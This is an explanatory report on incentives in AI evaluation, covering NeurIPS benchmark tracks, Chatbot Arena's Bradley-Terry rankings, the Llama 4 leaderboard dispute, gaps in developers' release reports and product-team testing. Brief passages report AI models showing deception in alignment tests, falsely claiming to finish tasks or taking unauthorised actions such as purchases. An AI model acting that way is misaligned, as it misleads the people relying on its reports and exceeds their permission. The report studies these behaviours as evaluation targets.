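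Making the two tracks more alike may raise the datasets track's prestige, but it also brings in reviewers and procedures from a system that developed around algorithms. The complaints about novelty came in the year the tracks were most closely aligned. NeurIPS published no comparable figure for earlier years, so this may be a coincidence.

### New benchmarks and the upkeep of old ones

Credit for publishing benchmarks can also produce too many of them. In 2025, 84% of the papers that the track accepted introduced new datasets. That figure alone doesn't show an excess, because the track invited datasets, and a new one may replace a test that models have saturated or correct an old one's mistakes. A stronger argument is that authors get their credit on acceptance, before anyone has found the wrong answers or the loopholes in the grader. Fixing these later takes time and earns no further paper,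 which makes upkeep an unmeasured task in the terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, whereas publication is measured.

NeurIPS has made authors responsible for maintaining their datasets since 2021, and the 2025 hosting rule partly enforces this. More than 80% of the accepted papers used one of four established platforms, while another 13% used the authors' own sites or other custom arrangements. Although a good host keeps the files available, authors still have to correct wrong labels and retire tests that have become too easy. NeurIPS can reject a paper for broken links, but it has much less power over authors two years after publication.

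The conference does give some credit for checking other people's work. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces 16 papers from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, now an official track for attempts to reproduce published results. The evaluations track also welcomes audits and repeat studies. A researcher who would rather test an old benchmark than build a new one therefore has somewhere to submit, although 16 papers is few beside the hundreds that the evaluations track accepts. Both tracks also reward single investigations that make good papers, and most maintenance is too routine to make one.

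*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the best idea of the condition of public benchmarks. It describes a database of 635 benchmarks, 5,816 models and about 102,000 reported results. For each benchmark, software uses a language model to extract information from repositories and papers and fill in a standard form, with entries such as how the makers built the test and what its limits are. The documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete.

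Some of the blanks are probably there because the software missed information that the benchmark's makers had written down. Reuel and colleagues consider a partly completed form useful and don't expect anyone to fill in every field. But they had already limited the form to items that tend to appear in published material. Even if the software missed two-thirds of what was there, the median benchmark would still lack about two-thirds of the information the form covers.

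In the same study, 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. This matters for upkeep because people often discover faults in a benchmark when a second team runs it and gets a different answer. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences of that size may come from different settings rather than a faulty test, but a reader with only one report would not know there was anything to explain.

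These figures do not measure how often benchmarks are abandoned. A benchmark may have thousands of users but only one reported result for each model. The database has a field for whether a benchmark is maintained, obsolete or replaced by a newer version, but the software cannot fill it in, so it stays empty unless the developers volunteer the information. A benchmark that its developers have dropped without saying so therefore looks much like one they still maintain.

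### Calls for a science of evaluation

Conference papers can reward people who study evaluation, but they can't pay for testing that has to go on for years. Several groups have asked for more than publication credit. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made an early call for a science of evaluations in a 2024 essay. Weidinger and colleagues developed the idea in 2025, drawing three lessons from industries with a longer history of safety testing.

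Tests should track what happens in real use, including after release. Reports to a US database of suspected vaccine side effects helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities then issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. Trials before approval are unlikely to catch such effects. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's benchmark scores with what goes wrong once people use it, and then change the benchmark. For example, if users often misunderstand code that works, a coding test should also measure whether people can read the code.

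Testers also have to keep revising what they measure. The car industry first focused on drivers' mistakes. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to whether the car protected its occupants in a crash, and European rules later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A benchmark isn't revised in this way if its authors publish it once and leave it alone.

The last lesson is that all this needs permanent institutions. Weidinger and colleagues cite an estimate by the US road safety agency that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. This is only partial evidence for spending money on tests, because the agency's standards had legal force and its monitoring had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. A laboratory that published crash-test results but had no power over manufacturers might have saved far fewer people. The comparison is also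 imperfect because a car has a fairly definite purpose, whereas people use a language model for almost anything. Weidinger and colleagues accept that this makes it harder to decide what to measure.

They ask for money for shared testing platforms, auditing tools, monitoring after release and long studies of how people interact with AI systems, and cite the cost of running HELM, a large Stanford benchmark, to show how expensive such work has become. They also want better documentation norms, which cost much less. Their example is model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model. The model card template asks for separate results for different groups of people, and they credit it with making that practice more common.

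Reuel and colleagues are more sceptical about forms that people fill in by hand, and write that such documentation has not been widely adopted. NeurIPS's experience in 2025 suggests that whether authors complete it depends largely on whether they have to. Only 11.9% of initial submissions lacked the required licence and 4.9% the required description of the dataset, but few authors filled in an optional extension on how they had collected the data and what biases it might have. In 2026 NeurIPS asked for the extension too, and told reviewers to check it. A conference can get this work done without a budget for it because authors want their papers accepted.

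*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) is about an earlier stage, when evaluators decide what a test should measure. It argues that AI researchers should borrow from the social sciences, where people have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract, disputed concepts such as ideology and democracy. Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework from political science, which moves from a broad idea to an explicit definition, then to an instrument such as a set of instructions for annotators, and finally to the measurements.

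Their main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first has to choose which groups to consider and what counts as demeaning. Research in linguistics and psychology suggests specific patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The evaluator can then define how demeaning a model's reply is as the number of these patterns it contains. After settling on a definition, the evaluator chooses who will do the counting. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers are cheaper but may need more training. The evaluator also has to write guidelines and run pilot studies to find out where annotators disagree.

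Keeping the definition separate from the instrument makes a bad result easier to diagnose. If a colleague points out that the list of patterns omits common slurs, the definition is at fault, and more careful annotators won't help. If two annotators using the same list get different counts, the definition may be fine and the guidelines need work. Separating the two also lets people who can't read the code, such as members of the groups concerned, argue about the definition.

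Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Establishing it takes several kinds of evidence, and Wallach and colleagues list seven. The weakest is whether the test looks reasonable, which anyone can judge but is a matter of opinion. Others include whether its results agree with those of related tests and whether they predict something outside the test. Evidence gathered in one setting may not hold in another, so a developer who uses an existing benchmark for a new purpose has to check its validity again.

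Much of this would happen before anyone had a score to report. It would need linguists, psychologists and annotators with time for pilot studies, and an AI team that budgets only for engineers and computing would not have them. AI researchers would also need to treat arguments about definitions as part of the work. Before 2021, a NeurIPS paper that offered only a better definition of harmful text would have had no table of improved scores to persuade reviewers. Its authors can now at least cite a rule from the 2026 instructions in their defence.

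## Chatbot Arena and the rewards of a high rank

NeurIPS gives credit to people who build tests, but the credit from leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by score, goes to the companies whose models do well. The best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and is now Arena, a company that investors value at billions of dollars. That valuation is difficult to reconcile with the claim that evaluation gets too little money.

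### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to the site types a prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor may continue the conversation and then picks the better answer, calls it a tie or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't sway it. The visitor is the grader and has no stored answer to check against. The Next Web (2026) points out that the votes record which answer people prefer, whether or not it is correct.

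Simply counting wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, then converts them to a scale like the one used in chess, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. If one model scores 1300 and another 1200, the ratio of their strengths is 10^(100/400), or 1.78. Leaving ties aside, the stronger model should therefore win 1.78 / 2.78 of their contests, or 64%. With a 10-point lead, it should win only 51.4%, an advantage no individual user would notice.

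### What a high rank is worth

The most visible reward is publicity. In November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st, with an announcement each time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They doubted that any company could develop a new model in a week, and suspected that Google had been testing several versions at once.

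The evidence that rank brings customers is weaker. *LMArena's $100M Vision*, notes on an interview with Arena's co-founder and chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says that Google's image model Nano Banana changed Google's market share overnight and moved its stock by billions of dollars. Angelopoulos benefits if people believe this, and users may have adopted the model because it was good, not because it ranked highly.

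Developers don't disclose whether engineers get bonuses or promotions when their chatbot ranks first. A rank would be easy to reward, since it is a single public number that any manager can look up. Raising it is a clear example of the measured task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, while the unmeasured task is checking whether the voters' favourite chatbot is also accurate.

There is better evidence that rankings influence decisions, and few evaluations have as much influence. The Next Web reports that labs refer to the rankings before releases. Singh and colleagues explain that a developer usually finishes with several candidate versions, each stronger on different tasks, and that a clear lead on an Arena-style leaderboard can decide which one it releases.

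### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Maverick model that people could download was a different version, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one that had won the votes.

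In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules. AINews quotes Meta as telling TechCrunch that the experimental model was a chat-optimised version "that also performs well on LM Arena". Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

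The downloadable version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's post that puts it 32nd. That position rests on one post, but a fall of close to 30 places is too large to be due to chance. The votes seem to have measured the experimental model's appeal well enough, but readers took the result to describe a product that Meta had not submitted.

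### An audit led by a competitor

Singh and colleagues published their audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, later the same month. Most of them worked at Cohere, which develops language models that compete on the leaderboard, and the rest worked at universities and a non-profit institute. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in unusually few contests. The paper discloses both Cohere's involvement and the reason for the investigation. NeurIPS included the paper in its 2025 conference.

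The researchers assembled records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Those records left out private tests, so they also collected 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which developer had made them. Models sometimes misidentify their developer, so the resulting counts are approximate.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 privately tested model versions to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4, and ten to Google. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images brings Meta's total to 43. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test many versions privately and publish the score of only the one it released.

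The audit also found that some developers received far more data than others. When a company runs its own model for Arena, it sees every prompt that visitors send to that model, which gives it a free supply of realistic questions. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests, whereas no model from Reka exceeded 3.3%.

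To measure how much such data helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, where an AI judge compared each answer with one from a similar-sized Llama model. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

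Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned the peculiarities of Arena's questions without improving in general. They may be right, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts in their sample came back word for word in January, which makes one month's questions useful preparation for the next. But the drop on MMLU is small, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test, would probably miss a real improvement in conversation. The experiment shows that Arena data helps with Arena-like questions, but not how much it helps elsewhere.

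The audit also found that Arena had in effect stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed 47 as retired. Bradley-Terry scores can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as shared opponents link them and the questions stay much the same. But Arena's mix of questions changed between April 2023 and January 2025, when the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one while the tasks were changing altered the order of all four.

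### The best of ten equal models

Private testing can raise a score even if no version is better than any other. Suppose a company submits ten equally good versions, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of ten such errors is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 15 points too high. The excess grows with the number of versions, but more and more slowly.

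| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess in the best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

An error of 10 points is realistic for a model with little more than a thousand votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice without telling the operators, and it scored 1052 and then 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between the two scores. A 17-point lead means winning only 52.4% of contests, so a chance difference of this size is almost no evidence of quality, but it can move a model several places up the table.

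The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. When the versions differ, choosing the one that voters like best raises the score by more than luck alone would, and the advantage lasts.

The paper's simulated estimates are less reliable. In one passage, testing ten versions adds about 100 points to the best score, while in another, testing 20 adds about 50. If the scores are normally distributed, these figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively, so the estimates depend almost entirely on the researchers' assumptions.

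### The operators' reply and the new rules

Arena made the same criticism in its reply, calling the choice of spread arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. That is consistent with the calculation above, since 50 versions with an error of 5 points each would give 11. Arena also replied that the margins of error for the model submitted twice overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. This is correct but misses the point, because a company exploits random differences when it reports its best result.

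How quickly the excess due to luck shrinks depends on whether Arena keeps counting votes cast before the release. If it pools 2,000 of those with 2,000 new votes, a 15-point excess would only halve. Counting only the new votes would remove the excess immediately.

The two sides' data differ less than their argument suggests. Arena disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the share at 40.9%. The paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6%.

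Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many private versions as the system could handle, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere itself, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. The absence of academic laboratories is weak evidence of favouritism, because few of them have a stock of unreleased chatbots. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena skipped over the selective reporting in its first response. He argued that selective reporting encouraged companies to game the system, and that the hidden scores would have shown how well they were doing at building useful models.

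Arena has since adopted some of the audit's recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with the policies in LMArena (September 2025) and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026).

| Recommendation | What Arena did |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the score of every private version | Still shares these scores only with the developer |
| Set a public limit, such as three versions at a time | Allows several versions, limited only by the system's capacity |
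| List all retired models | Keeps a public list |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportion | No such rule |
| Choose contests so as to reduce uncertainty | Favoured high-scoring and uncertain models in 2025; in 2026, chances are typically equal, with a boost for new or leading models |

Arena also marks a score as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. Under a 2026 rule, a developer that wants a ranking before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, so the rule would have caught the Llama 4 problem. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test or hide the result. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps these rules and still lets developers withdraw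 private tests. The score inflation from picking the best of many versions is therefore smaller and better labelled than in early 2025, but the public still can't see how many versions a company tried.

### Who pays Arena

In its first year, the project relied on sponsorship. Its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), acknowledges the data science site Kaggle, the investment firm a16z and several others, as well as partial support from companies including Google and Microsoft. Investors put in $100 million in May 2025. On 6 January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reported the same figures. The company raised a further $200 million in October, according to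 UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

Those sums are bets on future profits. Customers' payments are better evidence of what evaluation is worth to its users, and these have also grown quickly. LMArena launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025, and by December its sales were running at more than $30 million a year. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, put the annual rate at over $100 million by the middle of 2026.

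The customers are AI developers and other large companies, and LMArena names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with. They pay for detailed analysis of how their models perform with users in fields such as software engineering, law and medicine. In its funding announcement, LMArena also lists "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data" among the things customers want, so some of the revenue may come from material for improving models, which developers would buy even if they cared little about measurement. Neither announcement gives the amount.

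Arena also has an unusual cost advantage, because its graders get free access to the models instead of pay. Angelopoulos counted more than 82 million votes. If each took a minute, that is about 1.4 million hours of work, which would cost about $20 million at the $15 an hour that US data workers typically earned in the 2025 union survey. A test that needs physicians or software maintainers as graders can't get their work for free.

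Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a business similar to Arena's, with about ten employees and 5.3 million users. Its main income comes from leading AI developers, which buy private evaluations, data on people's preferences and benchmarking for launch day.

In late 2026 new models still routinely appeared on Arena's leaderboard. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) records the Chinese models GLM-5.4 and MiniMax-M4 joining the site's coding and agent rankings on 2 and 3 December. Angelopoulos reported more than ten million visitors a month.

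### Paid rankings and unpaid checks

Arena's revenue shows that some AI companies will pay outsiders for evaluation. It also shows one way around the public-good problem. Arena gives the ranking away, which attracts voters and attention, and charges for private analysis that it can withhold from anyone who doesn't pay. Rival companies don't have to agree on how to split the cost.

The method works for tests whose results help a company sell or improve its product. It is less clear who would pay to check whether the votes measure what people think they measure. Arena's users lean towards software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a released sample of 33,000 conversations that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. A study of whether the models Arena's users prefer also make fewer mistakes at work would need experts, months of follow-up and a sponsor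 willing to publish an unwelcome answer. A developer at the top of the leaderboard has little reason to sponsor such a study. The most thorough check of the leaderboard so far came from a competitor with a grievance, working with academics.

Ranking attracts money, but so does some careful measurement. Arena funds independent academic research on evaluation, and some of its customers presumably want to know how their models do with lawyers or doctors and will act on the answer. Arena has also begun to rank models on behaviour that a satisfied user might never notice. Its alignment ranking, launched in October 2026, covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. UA.News reports that several OpenAI models led the preliminary table, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

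A ranking like that makes Arena's independence more important. Arena has named OpenAI as one of the companies it works with. Nothing suggests that this affected the order, but a company that makes its money from the developers it ranks will keep being asked whether it is independent. Arena has published its ranking code and releases a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

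## What AI developers test and report, and what they leave out

A company that releases a model decides which of its own test results to publish. The company usually publishes them in a model card, a system card (a similar document for a whole AI system) or a technical report. Customers and regulators mostly rely on these documents instead of running tests themselves.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project than *Evaluation Cards* with the same first author, compared 186 of these release reports with 248 papers, websites and leaderboards that appeared later, most of them by outsiders. It covers seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, uneven performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It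 leaves out tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and general capability tests, which developers publish in large numbers. A company that scores low here may still publish many test results.

### Scores for detail

A report scored 0 on a subject if it didn't mention any evaluation, and 1 if it made only a vague statement, such as that the company checks for bias. A concrete result with little about the method scored 2, and a description detailed enough to understand or repeat the evaluation scored 3. For environmental and financial costs, a developer could get a 1 by naming the hardware and running time, from which readers might estimate the cost. Sixteen volunteers scored the reports. On 390 entries that two volunteers scored independently, both gave the same score 85% of the time.

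The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, not how good the test was or how well the model did on it.

| Subject | Release reports with no evaluation | Average score, companies' release reports | Outside evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Uneven performance | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
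| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

The last column counts each model that a source evaluated separately, so one leaderboard can contribute many evaluations.

Google's release reports had one of the highest overall averages, 1.30. They scored 2.0 on both bias and sensitive content, while outside evaluations of Google's models scored 2.8 and 2.7. OpenAI averaged 0.74 across the seven subjects, Anthropic 0.51 and xAI zero. In the study's preprint, everything developers reported about their own models averaged 0.72, compared with 2.62 for outside evaluations.

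Much of that gap comes from how the researchers scored the reports. They scored every release report on all seven subjects and entered a zero for each subject it left out, but they scored an outside study of bias only on bias. About two-thirds of the entries for release reports are zeros. Judging from the published averages, release reports scored about 1.7 on the subjects they did cover. Developers still give less detail than outsiders on those subjects, but the difference is about one point instead of two.

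Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that controls for the developer, its country and the year. They estimated that a developer's odds of reaching any given level of detail were about a ninth of an outsider's on financial costs, and about a hundredth on uneven performance. But the regression uses the same zeros, so it doesn't remove the problem.

### Untested or unpublished

A zero can mean that the company ran no test, ran one but didn't publish the result, or published the result later. A developer that admitted to not testing for something would also have scored 0, but Reuel and colleagues found no such admission in any of the reports. Adding "we did not test this" to a report would take almost no effort and would be useful to customers, but critics could quote it.

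A company that publishes nothing about the cost of a training run it paid for is almost certainly withholding a figure it could work out, because it has the invoices. The same is largely true of what it pays its data workers or their employers. Finding out whether a model reveals personal information from its training data, however, takes a deliberate test, which the company may never have run.

The interviews that accompanied the study contain hints that developers withhold some results and never run some tests. An interviewee who develops evaluations at a company in Canada said that companies don't report environmental costs because they don't want to look bad, which suggests that they withhold information. A university researcher said that some kinds of bias depend so much on context that no tests for them exist. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the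 model came out, and those results could have come from old tests or new ones.

Outsiders can learn some of what developers don't report by testing the model themselves, if they can get access to it. They can't learn about labour conditions this way, and the researchers found no outside evaluations of them.

### The decline after 2022

Developers have become less open about environmental impact. In the preprint's quarterly figures, the average score on this subject fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. But the first figure comes from only four models, and the mix of companies changed as more began releasing models.

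Following one company over time avoids this problem. Meta scored 3 on bias for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but never more than 1 for any later release up to Llama 4. Its disclosure did not decline in every area, however, since it scored 3 on environmental costs for Llama 4.

One interviewee, who designs models at a US company, said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". This explanation only partly fits the timing at Meta, whose score had already dropped with Llama 3 in April 2024. Bias scores across all developers were also erratic, averaging 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third, when the sample contained 11 models. The data end there, so they can't show whether the recovery lasted.

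### Customers, compliance and other reasons

Reuel and colleagues concluded from interviews that developers give these disclosures low priority unless disclosing helps them sell the product or comply with rules. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. They interviewed ten people, whom they found through their own professional contacts. Five worked at for-profit companies, and the conclusion rests mainly on what one of those five said. The researchers also planned to show interviewees charts of the gaps before asking for explanations, and their question about barriers included examples such as time, legal risk, reputational damage and lack of resources.

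The scores provide a rough independent test of whether customers drive disclosure. Companies' average score is highest for sensitive content, as we would expect if they reported most on whatever embarrasses corporate buyers. The university researcher explained that companies worry about toxic output because it fits the way they already manage risk. Another interviewee, who evaluates models at a startup, gave a simpler explanation, that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than the other subjects. About half of outsiders' evaluations were also on sensitive content, even though outsiders have no product to sell, so their choices support this explanation at least as well as the one about customers.

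If commercial motives were the main obstacle to disclosure, universities and non-profits would disclose much more than companies. Non-profits and companies both averaged 0.56 across the seven subjects, and universities averaged 0.77. The large difference was on environmental impact, where universities averaged 1.50, non-profits 1.33 and companies 0.59. This is weak evidence, because only 20 of the 186 reports came from universities and non-profits, but it suggests that commercial caution explains the lack of reporting on environmental impact better than the lack of reporting on privacy or bias.

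The compliance half of the claim is harder to check, because the study doesn't compare subjects before and after a law required disclosure. Reuel and colleagues recommend such requirements. They also recommend public tools for measuring energy use, which would make reporting cheaper for small developers, and legal protection for companies that report in good faith, since fear of lawsuits may discourage disclosure. None of the interviewees they quote blamed a launch deadline.

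### An insider on rewards

A company can report evaluation results only if someone there has done the work, and that work may be poorly rewarded. In his 2024 essay *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei wrote that building evaluations is "usually not rewarded as much as modeling work". Wei was writing from experience, having made two benchmarks that leading developers used, MGSM and BIG-Bench Hard. But this is one person's impression, and he gives no figures on pay or promotion.

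According to Wei, evaluations determine what researchers work on, and choosing which one to optimise is a key part of a team leader's job. If he is right, the people who write evaluations have a great deal of power over the field but get less credit than those who score well on them.

Part of the reason may be how benchmarks succeed. Wei counts an evaluation as successful if researchers trust it and use it in breakthrough papers. A benchmark therefore becomes famous when somebody else's model does well on it, as MMLU did through papers on Google's models. Wei used to offer to run his tests on colleagues' models, because people whose model did well would then promote the test. He also advised getting support from managers, who can ask their staff to run a test. Both are sensible ways to get a good test adopted, but they would work less well for a test that makes every model look bad.

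Wei's practical advice is mostly about making tests that researchers won't find frustrating to use. He recommends at least 1,000 questions. On 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 5 points, so its score would jump around by chance when someone checked it during training. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points. He also says grading has to be almost perfect, because a researcher who finds one wrongly marked answer may dismiss the whole test. He stopped using Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, once the answer key was more likely to be wrong than GPT-4 when they disagreed.

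Wei also insists on a single overall number, and thinks that the first version of HELM suffered from having too many metrics. This preference puts most of the subjects that Reuel and colleagues studied at a disadvantage. A test of bias that produces different results for different groups and settings may be more accurate than a single score, but by Wei's reasoning fewer researchers will use it.

### Safety staff at OpenAI

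Much of the recent public testimony from inside AI developers is about OpenAI, and most of it covers safety in general, with evaluation as one part. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's model launches, resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

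Robinson had an unusually good view of how launches and safety reports fit together, so his account is decent evidence that launch schedules put pressure on safety work. It is much weaker evidence about the standing of evaluators, because the passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* are about overconfidence and a culture of fixing problems after they arise, and don't mention testers' pay or promotion. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators.

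OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, five days before the essay appeared, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, reportedly said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and had shown more deception. This is good evidence that the company's tests influence its decisions. However, it isn't clear whether OpenAI had set a threshold beforehand, and it released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

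Control of testing at OpenAI has also changed. The Next Web reports that Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left as OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research, a change meant to give safety a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. The drawback of such a merger is that testers answer to managers whose main job is to build better models. The GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation came after the merger, so the new arrangement did not stop testers from blocking a launch.

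Earlier reorganisations add to the concern. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control future, more capable systems. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI later closed its teams on readiness for advanced AI and on the company's mission. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists further departures, including the head of ethics, who left after less than a year.

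All of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from one company. Staff who leave angry are also more likely to publish an essay than contented staff who stay. The departures suggest that safety work at OpenAI has been an unstable career, but they don't show whether an evaluation engineer there earns less or waits longer for promotion than a colleague who trains models.

### Product teams and the vibe check

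Companies that build products on AI models may seem to neglect evaluation more than they do. Product teams try out their own product all day, notice when an answer looks wrong and change something, a practice sometimes called a "vibe check". Van der Maden and colleagues, who interviewed 19 people working on such products, regard vibe checks as a reasonable way to deal with systems whose output varies and is hard to define in advance. In one of their examples, Google's NotebookLM team wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, but rating scales didn't capture this, partly because whether a joke is funny depends so much on context.

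A vibe check catches common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose a developer reads 20 answers after each change. A fault that affects one answer in five has a 99% chance of showing up at least once, but one that affects one in a hundred has only an 18% chance. Missing rare faults may be fine for a podcast. Van der Maden and colleagues also mention a product that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients, where a single error could reverse a diagnosis.

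Informal testing can also take a lot of time. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft teams, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing accounted for 76.6% of effort and only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms. A developer who reads answers by hand has to read them again after the next change, whereas an automated test can run again with little further work.

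Andrew Ng, who teaches and writes about AI, explains in *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications* why formal testing is hard for teams building applications on large language models. If a product has to give one right answer, such as which department should receive a customer's email, the team needs a set of examples labelled with the correct answers, which is expensive but manageable. If the product writes summaries or articles, experts can't read the output after every small change, so many teams use an AI judge. Ng has found the judge's verdicts sometimes too noisy for him to tell whether a change helped.

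In Ng's example, testing 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 examples each, at one cent per example, costs $200. This felt like a sudden increase because development on many of his projects had cost almost nothing until the tests began. Employing a software engineer for a day often costs more than $200, so the waiting may be the bigger deterrent. Ng says that a run can take from tens of minutes to hours. At half an hour each, 20 consecutive runs would take ten hours. A team that doesn't fully trust the result will often be tempted to ship the change now and leave the formal test for later.

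A survey in *AlphaEval* (2026) suggests that many young companies put off building evaluations. The survey went to 50 companies connected with a startup accelerator, and 27 replied. In 19 of them, developers did the testing as a side task. Seven had no explicit criteria for a good result, nine relied on checking a small set of examples by hand, and only three had a structured test set that ran automatically. Seventeen had little confidence in their evaluation, so simple complacency is an unlikely explanation, though the sample is small and comes from a single accelerator. Developers whose main job is to add features have little time to build tests, and a startup with a handful of staff may have nobody else to do it.

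Better release reports from model developers would not solve this problem. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper based on practitioners' experience, points out that a product can add risks that tests of the underlying model never measured, such as unauthorised transactions. A company that builds a shopping agent can read everything the model's developer has published about bias or hate speech and still not know how often the agent will buy something without permission. The company has to measure that itself, with the agent connected to its own tools and payment system.

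## SWE-bench Verified and the market for training graders

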